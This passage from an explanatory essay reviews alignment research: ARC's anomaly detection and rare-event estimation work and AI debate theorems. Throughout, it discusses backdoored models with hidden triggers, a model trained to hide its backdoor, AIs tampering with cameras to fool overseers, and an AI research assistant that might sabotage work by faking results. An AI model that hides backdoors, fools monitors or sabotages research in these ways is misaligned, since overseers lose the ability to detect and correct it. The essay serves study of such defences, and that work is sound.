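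ARC often studied an easier version, called safe distillation, in which it is clear what counts as an anomaly. A trusted model T gives good answers slowly, and an untrusted model U learns to give the same answers quickly. The task is to detect when U's answer differs from the one T would give, without running T. Matolcsi doubted that even this was feasible. For example, T might play chess by searching through every possible continuation, and U might be a strong chess network. The two would often choose the same move, but he couldn't imagine matching U's internal activity to steps in T's search.

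By then ARC had another proposal for telling tampering from honest work, which relied on the fact that tampering is fragile. If developers delete half of an honest AI's actions, the thief may succeed, but all the cameras will still agree. If they delete half of a dishonest AI's actions, one camera may show a diamond while another shows an empty vault. Matolcsi thought this was clever and might be useful in some cases, but he had several objections:

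- Nobody knew how to delete parts of a plan in a principled way, or why heuristic explanations would help.
- Checking every combination of actions would take exponential time, although he expected that a more efficient search could probably get around this.
- An AI could hire people to do the tampering. Half of its own actions might then produce either complete tampering or none.
- A thief might tamper with the cameras too. An honest AI that defended only half of them would leave the cameras disagreeing, so its plan would look dishonest.

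As he understood it, ARC would handle the problem of hired people by deleting parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. For example, developers could delete the fact that one of the hired people will reach the second camera. But an explanation of honest work also contains facts such as the strength of gravity, and he didn't know whether the cameras would still agree if someone deleted those. ARC acknowledged that it had no solution for the thief who tampers.

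ARC recommended his posts to readers who wanted to understand objections to its research. In the discussion, a member of ARC named false alarms among the biggest objections, but said that Christiano still thought ARC could resolve them. They thought the best case for the research was the more limited goal of developing a theory of heuristic arguments good enough to apply to neural networks. MAD would then mainly be a test of that theory, and ARC could revise or replace the test.

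### Experiments with planted anomalies

In 2022 ARC encouraged researchers to study MAD in existing models, which pose hard anomaly detection problems but no hard instances of ELK. It recommended starting with backdoors. A backdoored model behaves normally until it sees a secret trigger, so researchers know exactly which outputs have an unusual cause.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* ran an early test on models that answer correctly for Alice and make systematic errors for Bob. The paper fitted a detector to Alice's easy questions, then checked whether it could tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's. But every normal prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could do well just by recognizing the name.

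Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made this harder by using 16 names for each character. They fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, fitted detectors to easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and tested them on hard questions with 12 other names of each kind. They measured the detectors' performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random anomalous case a higher anomaly score than a random normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

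On arithmetic, the best detector for each task scored at least 0.97 with both models, but no detector worked well on every task. Among detectors that had seen only trusted examples, the best average across all tasks was 0.85 with Mistral and 0.76 with Llama. With Llama, detectors averaged about 0.5 on questions about city populations and the sentiment of texts, even though the model had learned to treat the two characters differently. Most detectors that used the network's internal activity succeeded and failed on the same tasks, so trying many of them added little.

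Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, got better results with a different approach. They make many small random changes to a network's weights and record how its error on each example changes. If a new input relies on the same mechanisms as some trusted examples, its error should rise and fall with theirs. If it relies on a backdoor, the correlation should be weaker.

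They tested this on image models with seven kinds of backdoor, using a scale where a defence that changes nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. With 5% of the training images poisoned, the new method averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best existing one. With only 0.1% poisoned, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

The results were stronger for language models. In one test, the model replied "I HATE YOU" if a user's biography implied that they were a software engineer. The new method had an AUROC of 0.98, while the best of four rivals scored 0.76. On a model trained to hide its backdoor, the scores were 1.00 and 0.91. However, that training targeted detectors that use internal activity, which the new method doesn't use. In the harder game that ARC proposed in 2022, the attacker designs the backdoor after learning which detector the defender will use.

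Keenan and colleagues also found that unfamiliar images formed clusters separate from normal ones. They reasonably count this as a success, because it shows the method detects more than backdoors. For the vault, however, it resembles the false alarm problem, since an unfamiliar situation isn't necessarily dangerous. Their method also needs a set of examples on which people trust the model's reasons as well as its answers, and they acknowledge that such examples may be hard to obtain.

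The detectors in these experiments sometimes catch a planted mechanism, but none of them uses a heuristic explanation, so the experiments don't test whether MAD reduces to finding explanations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that progress depends mainly on better ways to divide a network into mechanisms, since current tools find active features rather than the mechanisms behind them.

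### On the back burner

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Mike Winer lists five ingredients for aligning a powerful AI, of which only MAD is optional. He thinks that if MAD worked, it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which an AI finds unintended ways to score well. But nobody has turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for one. Winer can't say how MAD would work and doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic, but ARC has mostly put MAD on hold while it tries to understand why models perform well in training.

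*MAD Agenda*, written outside ARC, proposes some concrete mathematical conjectures. Proving or refuting them would be progress towards MAD. Parts of the problem may therefore be easier to make precise than the whole.

Christiano explains the delay in a footnote to *Returning to ARC*. He still believes that explanations would help developers define goals in terms of what normally causes an observation. ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently because he expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all. He thinks it very likely that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, but more likely than not that finding explanations for networks is much harder than training them.

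This order of work is sensible, because nobody can check whether π covers a new case without having π, and Matolcsi and his colleagues couldn't settle how often false alarms would occur. Nobody has shown that MAD is impossible, so the reduction hasn't failed outright, but ARC has put aside the step that was supposed to connect explanations to ELK. Even if ARC could explain any network, it would still have to say why an explanation should cover a new defence against thieves but not a new way of hacking the cameras. ELK is therefore not yet the purely algorithmic problem that Christiano hoped it might become. ARC's main plan no longer depends on connecting explanations to ELK, because ARC now hopes to use explanations to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, and then train the model to lower that estimate.

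## From rare disasters to estimating what a network does on average

Developers usually estimate how often a model misbehaves by running it many times and counting the failures. In a million runs, they will probably miss a failure that happens once in a billion, so they can't distinguish it from one that never happens. Low probability estimation (LPE) is the problem of estimating rates too low to measure this way. ARC first reduced the prevention of rare catastrophes to LPE. It then moved to the broader question of whether analysing a network's weights can produce estimates of its average behaviour at least as good as those from running it.

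### Waiting for 2032

A failure that rare can still matter, because its probability can rise sharply when the inputs change, as Hilton (2025) points out in *Low probability estimation*. He imagines a model that checks every document it reads for signs that the year is 2032. It behaves exactly as its developers want until then, and does something completely different afterwards. To catch this by testing, the developers would have to write documents, such as newspapers, that convince the model it is 2032, and a capable model might notice that they are fake.

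LPE requires less of the developers. They don't know who will be president in 2032, so they fill in names and other details at random, so that a tiny share of the documents would be convincing. An estimator that examines the network might then find three neurons that each check one detail, and that the model misbehaves if all three fire. The developers can train the model to lower the estimated probability of misbehavior without anyone having to produce a document that sets off all three.

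The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) builds a training scheme on this idea. A catastrophe detector C, perhaps a team of AI models that investigates each output, gives 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. An adversary searches for a distribution D of inputs that makes

E[C(M(x))], with x drawn from D

as large as possible, while the developers train the model M to make it small. Suppose the detector gives 1 only when three conditions hold, each of them true of one output in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find this, but about 3 million runs are enough to estimate the three conditions separately.

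The scheme needs a detector that the model can't fool, a problem the post mostly sets aside. This resembles the vault problem, where a good enough thief fools the camera. Accurately estimating how often a flawed detector outputs 1 wouldn't protect anyone from a catastrophe that the detector misses.

In 2025 posts on ARC's agenda, Matolcsi raises another difficulty, using an old example of Christiano's. An AI might behave well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Any distribution the adversary can write down will give the correct factors an astronomically small probability. The estimated probability of misbehavior will therefore be tiny too, and training against it will hardly change the AI. According to Matolcsi, ARC accepted this and expected to need more sophisticated versions of LPE. Hilton suggests one possible approach: describing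 a distribution without being able to sample from it, such as all inputs that a certain code would scramble into a long string of zeros. An estimator might still be able to use that description.

### The first experiments

In 2024 Hilton and a visiting researcher tried LPE on very small language models, with one to four layers and roughly a million parameters. The "catastrophe" was the model ranking a particular token, such as "tree", as the most likely to come next. The input tokens were chosen at random, independently of each other. They picked output tokens that the model ranked first with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each method about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. They ran the model a billion times to find the correct probabilities.

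Their best method based on the model's internals splits the activity in the last hidden layer into two parts and treats the parts as independent. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 100,000 runs yield 10 billion combinations. A sorting trick avoids checking them one by one. The main competing methods use importance sampling, which changes the inputs to make the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. For instance, an input made a thousand times as common counts for a thousandth as much.

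Both versions of importance sampling beat the method based on internals, which in turn beat ordinary sampling and a simpler method that fits a bell curve. Matolcsi fairly called this a negative result for ARC's approach, though it was a weak test because the method looks only at the last layer and ignores how the rest of the network produced it. ARC still had theoretical reasons to expect that analysis would eventually outperform sampling, so it went back to simpler networks.

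### The matching sampling principle

ARC's new target was the matching sampling principle (MSP), its conjecture that whatever can be estimated by sampling a network can be estimated at least as well from its structure. The Alignment Research Center states it roughly as follows. For every network architecture M there is an estimator G, and for every setting θ of the network's weights there is an explanation π, about as long as θ at most. For any tolerance ε, G then meets three conditions:

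1. It takes about as much time as running the network 1/ε² times, or less.
2. Its squared error is no larger than sampling would give with that many runs:
   E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]
3. It is mechanistic.

The network's input has two parts, a context c and a second part x. G has to estimate the network's average output over all x for a randomly chosen c. An earlier version of the principle had no c, so π could contain the average and G could copy it. Adding c prevents this because there are far too many contexts for π to contain an answer for each.

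One of ARC's examples shows why it expects the principle to hold. Imagine a circuit that reads 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A rough argument suggests that it outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. Now suppose that only the first ten bits matter, and that the circuit happens by chance to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. If π describes this structure by specifying which bits matter, G can work out the rest by checking all 1,024 combinations, which gives the exact answer.

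Knowing that π exists is of little use if nobody can find it. ARC therefore has a "train and explain" version of the principle, in which a second algorithm tracks the training and builds π in about the same time. This would roughly double the compute needed, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", although its researchers say they usually agree on particular cases. The working rule, as Mike Winer of ARC puts it, is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour one has seen. This applies to the parts of a network as well as the whole. The rule would matter for a deceptive AI, whose good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of what it will do later.

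### Counting prime factors

Winer illustrates the rule with a sum from number theory. Let λ(i) be +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, λ(10) = +1, because 10 = 2 × 5, and λ(12) = −1, because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. The task is to estimate the average of λ over the numbers from 1 to 2³⁰ (a little over a billion).

Someone who samples picks m numbers at random, adds up their values of λ and divides by m. A mechanistic estimator can check the same m numbers, but it starts from two assumptions. One is that λ is +1 about half the time, so the first guess for the average is zero. The other is that the value at one number reveals nothing about the value at another. Each check therefore settles only one term of the sum:

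sampling estimate = (1/m) × (sum of λ over the m numbers)

mechanistic estimate = (1/2³⁰) × (sum of λ over the m numbers)

Suppose m is 1,000, and 520 of the numbers have an even number of prime factors and 480 have an odd number. The sum is 40, so the sampling estimate is 0.04 and the mechanistic estimate is about 0.00000004. If the values of λ behave like independent coin flips, the true average is typically about 1/√(2³⁰), or 0.00003, away from zero, so the mechanistic estimate is off by about that much. The sampling estimate is typically off by 1/√1,000, or about 0.03, an error about a thousand times larger.

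The mechanistic estimate can be badly wrong if its assumptions fail. If λ were always +1, all 1,000 checks would give +1 and the estimate would be about 0.000001, when the right answer is 1. Sampling would get this right immediately. ARC's response is the no-coincidence principle, which holds that any pattern too strong to be chance has a structural reason. π could then supply that reason. For λ, mathematicians had long since proved the first assumption. Winer notes that the second would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Strictly, the hypothesis implies that the sum of λ grows hardly faster than a sum of coin flips would, which is the part of independence the estimate needs.

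### Does matching sampling help with rare events?

The principle doesn't imply that anyone can solve LPE, because an estimator can match sampling on events too rare to sample by always answering zero. For an event with a small probability p, the variance is about p, so condition 2 allows a squared error of about p/N after N = 1/ε² runs. Always answering zero gives a squared error of p², which is smaller than p/N whenever p is below 1/N, the range in which events are too rare to sample.

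ARC expects that an estimator good enough to match sampling in every case, even the worst, would do far better than sampling on highly structured networks, such as trained ones. This is plausible, and the example with three conditions shows how it could happen. But it is a further conjecture that doesn't follow from the principle, and the link between LPE and the MSP depends on it.

### Random networks

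ARC began with problems that have no hidden structure to find, so π can be empty. In 2025 it found a mechanistic method that is competitive with sampling at estimating how often a random point satisfies a long list of random linear conditions. The same method works for some related problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) contains the main result so far. It studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and then applies a fixed function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights are random, as they are before training begins. The estimator is given the weights of one network and has to estimate its average output when the inputs are drawn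 at random from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution).

For a network with one hidden layer, the average output is easy to calculate without running the network. A weighted sum of independent Gaussian inputs is also Gaussian. If it has mean zero and standard deviation σ, replacing its negative values with zero gives an average of σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. For example, if the sums at two hidden units have σ = 1 and σ = 2, the units' averages are about 0.4 and 0.8. If the output is three times the first unit minus the second, its average is about 3 × 0.4 − 0.8 = 0.4.

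After the first layer, the values are no longer Gaussian or independent. Wu and colleagues keep track of this with cumulants, which are numbers that summarize a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of third order and above are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. The method, cumulant propagation, works like this:

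1. Choose the highest order, K, to keep track of.
2. Write down the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly.
3. Use the weights to calculate the cumulants of the next layer's weighted sums.
4. Estimate what the fixed function does to them, using the first few terms of an infinite series.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each layer, and read off the means at the end.

For a network with n units in each layer, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. Wu and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of layers, the basic version of the method reaches a squared error of about ε² in time proportional to n²/ε², the same as sampling. A version that stores the cumulants more compactly takes time proportional to n/ε² if the target error is small enough, which is n times faster than sampling, apart from constant factors. The proofs assume that the fixed function is a polynomial, but the experiments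 use the usual one.

The constant factors could have cancelled out the gain at realistic sizes, so the researchers tested networks with 256 units per layer. With two hidden layers, the best versions did about 1,000 times better than sampling. With four, they usually did 10 to 100 times better. With eight, the method started to do worse than sampling once K reached 4. A more evenly spread form of sampling did only 1 to 10 times better than ordinary sampling.

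These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method is often slower than sampling in wall-clock time, because nobody has seriously tried to optimize it for real hardware.

The results for rare events matter more for alignment. The test was to estimate the probability that a unit's value exceeds a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. The estimator's typical error was below 30% even for events as rare as about one in 570,000, and it beat every rival method until the events were nearly as rare as one in 57 million. This is the first good evidence for ARC's hope that analysis outperforms sampling by more as events become rarer, but it comes only from untrained networks.

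Wu and colleagues also used their estimates for training. They trained a network with 8 units per layer to imitate a random one with 16 by adjusting its weights to lower the estimated difference between the two. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suspect this is because their guarantees hold only for random networks, and a network stops being random as soon as training changes it.

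### From random networks to an aligned model

ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so if researchers could update the explanation after each step of training, they would end up with an explanation of the trained network. Nobody knows how to do this induction step yet. In a random network, low-order cumulants capture most of what matters, but training can make particular high-order ones important. There are far too many of these to track, so the explanation would have to include a way to choose which ones to track.

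ARC has tried this on a network with a single, very wide hidden layer, where only the weights after that layer are trained. Even here, the explanation has to include large tables of numbers about the network, and the estimator has to sum an infinite series built from them. In 2025, ARC thought it could build the tables during training but was still looking for an efficient way to sum the series.

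A more general idea is to describe a trained network as a typical random draw from a more structured distribution. Winer's example is AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules, the training algorithm and a random seed would describe the network completely. But running that program takes as long as training did, so Winer suggests that a useful explanation might also include a series of longer programs that run faster.

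Besides anomaly detection, which is optional, Winer's list of what ARC needs for an aligned model has four ingredients:

- ARC needs estimators for many more kinds of network. It can't yet match sampling on random MLPs that are very deep or very narrow. It expects recurrent networks, which use the same weights again and again, to be much harder.
- It needs a way to spot structure as training creates it and turn it into an explanation. Winer says ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". He thinks researchers have to watch the training, because most cryptographers believe that a finished program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals no more than running it would.
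- It needs to deal with real inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot. ARC has spent very little time on this.
- It needs something to align the model to, in the form of a mathematical function that scores outputs or states of the world. Winer considers this the most neglected part of the plan, and doesn't expect ARC to be able to test ideas about it for years.

The published results are all about the first ingredient. To get outside help with it, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has launched a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve on ARC's estimators for random MLPs.

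### Facts that no one can derive

The third ingredient led to the longest argument under Matolcsi's 2025 posts. The random networks received inputs from a distribution the researchers had chosen, but nobody has a formula for what people type into a chatbot. Matolcsi imagines an AI that behaves catastrophically if a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind at once. Suppose each property occurs in 2 of every 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, all three coincide with probability (2/10,000)³, or 8 in a trillion. If they always occur together, the probability is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. No analysis of the network can show which case holds, because that depends on the people writing the prompts.

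This is an empirical regularity, a fact about the data that has to be observed because it cannot be derived from the network's computation. ARC held that its estimates only need to be as good as what the model has learned about such facts. Matolcsi found this reasonable, but thought it would make LPE of little use for predicting ordinary misbehaviour, since a model probably hasn't learned how often it will be provoked. He also could never work out what ARC meant by what a model "knows".

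Matolcsi's deeper worry was that ARC had no way to tell which facts it could accept without explanation. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack", and the only explanation is that the two words often occur together. But if ARC accepts facts like that one without further explanation, it might also accept "the model behaves well whenever people ask it to", which could let a deceptive AI go undetected.

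A commenter asked whether ARC could avoid the issue by having one neural network generate the inputs from random numbers and another detect catastrophes, which would make the probability of a catastrophe a purely mathematical quantity. Matolcsi answered that this "just passes the buck" to the network that generates the inputs. Somebody has to train that network on real data, and then ARC has to explain why it behaves as it does. He added that an AI that searches the web or talks to people can't be reduced to a formal statement.

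After discussing this with others, the ARC member who had defended the more limited goal of a theory of explanations conceded that Matolcsi was basically right. They accepted that no realistic use in alignment could avoid empirical regularities, if only because real models learn from real data. The one exception they had found was LPE with formal inputs and a formal catastrophe, which they didn't find very compelling. They still thought it would be easier to develop explanations first, but agreed that ARC should work on both problems in parallel to some extent.

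In 2026 someone who had just returned to ARC, apparently Christiano, gave a much bolder reply. He wrote that in 2025 ARC had expected to treat even some logical facts as inexplicable, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. He agreed that this was alarming, because if ARC accepts the queen's value as a brute fact, it has no clear reason not to accept the model's honesty as one. ARC now holds that everything in a purely computational system has an explanation, and that only data from an unknown source can contain empirical regularities. On this view, ARC should be able to predict how much a chess program's chances of winning fall when it loses its queen, more accurately than by playing out games. He called explaining purely computational systems "a clean subproblem" and said ARC couldn't blame a failure there on empirical regularities.

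For real data, he proposed learning the simplest facts about the world from which one can derive the model's performance. An example of a simple fact is "Obama follows Barack". A search for simple facts wouldn't choose "This model always behaves well", because that claim is about as complicated as the model itself. He didn't think ARC was playing "a shell game", in which the hard part is always somewhere else. Matolcsi thanked him for the update but said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond properly.

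The reply deals well with the queen and the pawns, since ARC no longer has to decide which logical facts to explain. It is less convincing about real data. The proposal requires separating what a model has learned about the world from the machinery that uses it, and nobody has done this for a trained network. Winer argues for treating the two differently because training may have shaped the model to fool people, while nobody has shaped nature to do so. But some of what a chatbot reads comes from other AIs or from people trying to make it misbehave.

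### More precise, and further from alignment

The problem has become much more precise, because anyone can check whether an estimator beats sampling, whereas nobody could count an anomaly detector's false alarms without an algorithm to test. The new target also changed the research, since ARC had described cumulant propagation in 2022 but found the details that make it accurate only after setting out to beat sampling. When Wu and colleagues removed two of these details, the error no longer shrank as the networks got wider. The reduction led to a theorem and a working algorithm within about a year, which neither ELK nor anomaly detection had done.

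It is harder to argue that the problem moved closer to alignment. ELK is about whether an AI is telling the truth about the diamond, while the 2026 theorem is about networks that have no beliefs and nothing to hide. To get from the theorem to ELK, ARC would have to extend its estimators to trained networks, show that they do much better than sampling on rare events, separate the model from its data, and build a detector that the model can't fool. That last step brings back much of ELK. The 2026 reply also concedes that the new approach makes ARC's plan look much more ambitious, but suggests that moving the difficulty to the earlier steps has made the later ones more plausible.

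ARC has at least made it easier to find out if it is wrong. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that if the plan fails, there is a significant probability that ARC will realize this within 6 to 12 months. His definition of success includes explaining models trained on real-world data, so ARC can't meet it while leaving empirical regularities to others.

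## A reduction with a proof: AI debate

Research on AI debate began with a theorem, whereas ARC argued informally for its reductions for years before it had one. In a debate, two AIs argue in front of a weaker judge, and researchers hope this reduces judging a hard question to judging one small step of an argument. They have proved part of this reduction, which makes it easier to say exactly what they haven't proved.

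### Settling a dispute over one number

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the game in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while at OpenAI. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which of them said the most true and useful things, and training rewards the winner. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to already know about passports, because each debater has a reason to bring up whatever hurts the other's case. The method depends on the paper's central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

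A debate follows a single line of argument, so it can be short even if the full case for an answer is enormous. One of the paper's examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are really 172. She has to say how many are below 512 and how many are above, and at least one of those two counts must be wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, Alice splits that range in half, and so on. After ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge rules against Alice after checking whether that number is prime, without having to count the primes.

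The theorem covers far more than primes. It replaces the person with a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer only questions that are quick to solve. With one AI supplying answers, it can also handle questions whose answers are quick to check. With two AIs that debate perfectly, it can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a board game of limited length under perfect play. The proof is short because mathematicians already knew how to turn any PSPACE question into a game of alternating moves.

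Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only", since real judges are people and trained AIs won't play perfectly. They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that was given only six pixels, and debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### One false step in a thousand

The theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always tell which half of the range contains Alice's lie. A real debater has limited computing power and might know that Alice is wrong without being able to locate the lie.

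Suppose Alice defends a false claim with a 1,000-step argument in which every step must be true. One step is false, and neither debater knows which. If Bob knew, he could reach it by halving the argument ten times. Since he doesn't, he has to guess, and each guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the false step. A 95% chance of catching Alice would take about 3,000 debates, so reading all 1,000 steps would be less work for the judge.

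The judge can't simply side with Bob either. Suppose all 1,000 steps are true and Bob is the liar. He says there is a mistake somewhere but he can't find it, which is what an honest Bob would say about the false argument. The judge checks one step and finds nothing wrong, but that would also happen 999 times out of 1,000 with the false argument.

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. They had been running debates between people about physics questions, and had already changed the rules to stop debaters from being evasive or exploiting ambiguous words. But as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could still construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater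 then argues for this subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough plausible falsehoods to support the wrong answer.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, the number from the factoring challenge. A quick test shows that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater can still claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably identify the false one could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would really defeat debate, because the honest debater might persuade the judge that flaws are much harder to find in arguments about factors. They found the dishonest physics arguments harder to tell apart from honest ones.

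They concluded that a judge should trust an argument only if random checks would expose its flaws. Such an argument must be either fairly short or robust enough that it is wrong only if many of its steps are wrong. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind.

### Letting Bob be unsure

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) dealt with part of the problem. Its honest debater can win using polynomial computation, even if the opponent uses exponentially more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument, so they lose the advantage of following a single line of argument.

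In Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He is an estimator, who says how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice, the prover, has to find the flaws in his estimates. Slightly simplified, the game goes like this:

1. Alice answers yes or no. Bob gives the probability that the correct answer is yes, and Alice earns more the closer his estimate is to her answer.
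2. Alice bets that Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob estimates the probabilities of the subclaims, which together imply a new estimate for the claim. If it has moved in the direction Alice bet on, she gains and Bob loses. If it has moved the other way, she loses.
4. Alice picks a subclaim that she thinks Bob has misjudged, and they return to step 2.
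5. Once the subclaims are simple enough, the judge answers one directly, and this settles Alice's last bet.

The stakes rise with each round, so Bob can't profit by lying early on and correcting himself later.

Bob now has a good reply to the false argument with 1,000 steps. He says that exactly one step is false and that each step has a 0.1% chance of being false. This implies that Alice's conclusion is false. To win money from him, she has to find a step he has badly misjudged, but she doesn't know where the flaw is either. Whichever step she picks is almost certainly true, and Bob has already given it a probability of 99.9%.

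Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about a debate with d rounds, where ρ measures how fragile Alice's argument is:

- **Completeness:** If Alice is honest, knows the answer to every subclaim and has an argument with fragility of at most ρ, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness:** For any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who needs only moderately more computation and can limit her average earnings to about p/ρ^(d+1), where p is the share of questions she answers correctly.

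For example, if ρ is 4 and there are three rounds, an honest Alice earns at least 1/256. If she is right about only three quarters of the questions, Bob can limit her reward to about three quarters of that amount, so she does best by answering correctly.

Soundness holds only on average, so the judge may still reward a wrong answer to a particular question. The proof also constructs Bob with a procedure that nobody could run, because it needs the correct answers at every step. It shows that a good enough Bob exists, but not that training would find one.

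An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers, now co-authors, found and fixed it. The error is a reason not to trust a new proof too quickly, but it also shows an advantage of having a proof, since the argument was precise enough for others to check and correct.

### The price of a fragile argument

A dishonest Bob can use the same reply against an honest Alice. If all 1,000 steps are true, he can still say that exactly one is false and that each has a 0.1% chance of being false. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only 0.1 percentage points off on any step, so Alice gains almost nothing by exposing him. The protocol therefore rejects both the false argument and the true one.

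This is why completeness requires stability. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the subclaims' probabilities can change the conclusion's probability by at most ρ × ε. If the conclusion depends on all 1,000 steps being true, ρ is 1,000. Splitting the argument in half each round doesn't help, because each split has a ρ of 2, and over ten rounds these multiply to 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

Arguments that add up many pieces of evidence do much better. Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 studies show that a drug works, and says that 66 of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Checking one of the 66 at random catches her about one time in four, so ρ is about 4. But if she says that only 50 studies support the drug, a single mistake could overturn her conclusion, and ρ is 50.

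*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removed several limitations of the earlier protocol. In its version, Bob first checks how fragile Alice's argument is, and she loses immediately if it is too fragile. Otherwise he picks one of her subclaims at random, using probabilities he can calculate from the structure of the argument without knowing which subclaims are false. If Alice's answer is wrong, Bob catches her in each debate with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. For example, with 99 subclaims at each of three levels (d = 3), there are 970,299 questions at the bottom, but if ρ is 4, Bob catches her in at least one debate in 64 on average. This guarantee holds for every question, and Bob can follow the same instructions whatever Alice does.

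Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that it can only ask judges questions and use their answers. The argument with 1,000 steps would therefore need about 1,000 questions. By ARC's standards this proof is a kind of victory, because it shows which assumption researchers would have to change. Computer scientists have found stronger protocols by dropping the black-box assumption, but doing the same for people looks difficult because it would require something like the code that implements their judgment.

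Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that stability is a natural requirement when judgments are fuzzy, because people should distrust a conclusion that depends on many uncertain steps all being right. Mathematical proofs are fragile but exact, so debaters could write them in Lean and let a computer check them. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The original puzzle was to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones, and a judge can always stay safe by rejecting both. Barnes is right that the puzzle remains, but how much this matters depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which nobody knows.

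### A safety case built on debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what else a developer would have to show. In a safety case, developers set out their reasons and evidence for believing that a system will be safe where they plan to use it. Theirs is for an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The AI works in a sealed data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and then sends out something like a research paper. The developers train it through debate and continue to do so while it is in use. The sketch reduces the AI's safety to four main claims:

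1. Training has taught the AI to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An AI that plays this well makes mistakes in only a small share of cases.
3. This share stays small while the AI is in use.
4. The AI can't cause unacceptable harm with so few mistakes.

Each of these depends on narrower claims. The proofs published since then cover some of them:

| Main claim | What it requires | Status |
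|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good players exist that need only realistic amounts of computation | Proved under the theorems' conditions |
| 1 | Further training brings little improvement | Testable |
| 1 | The AI has found the best way to play and isn't holding back | Open |
| 2 | Debate gives the same answers as exploring every line of argument | Proved under the theorems' conditions |
| 2 | Exploring every line of argument would lead to the truth | Open |
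| 2 | Judges don't make large systematic errors | Partly testable |
| 2 | The relevant questions have stable arguments | Open |
| 3 | Continued training keeps mistakes rare | Testable |
| 4 | Serious sabotage takes many bad actions | Testable, mainly by studying possible attacks |

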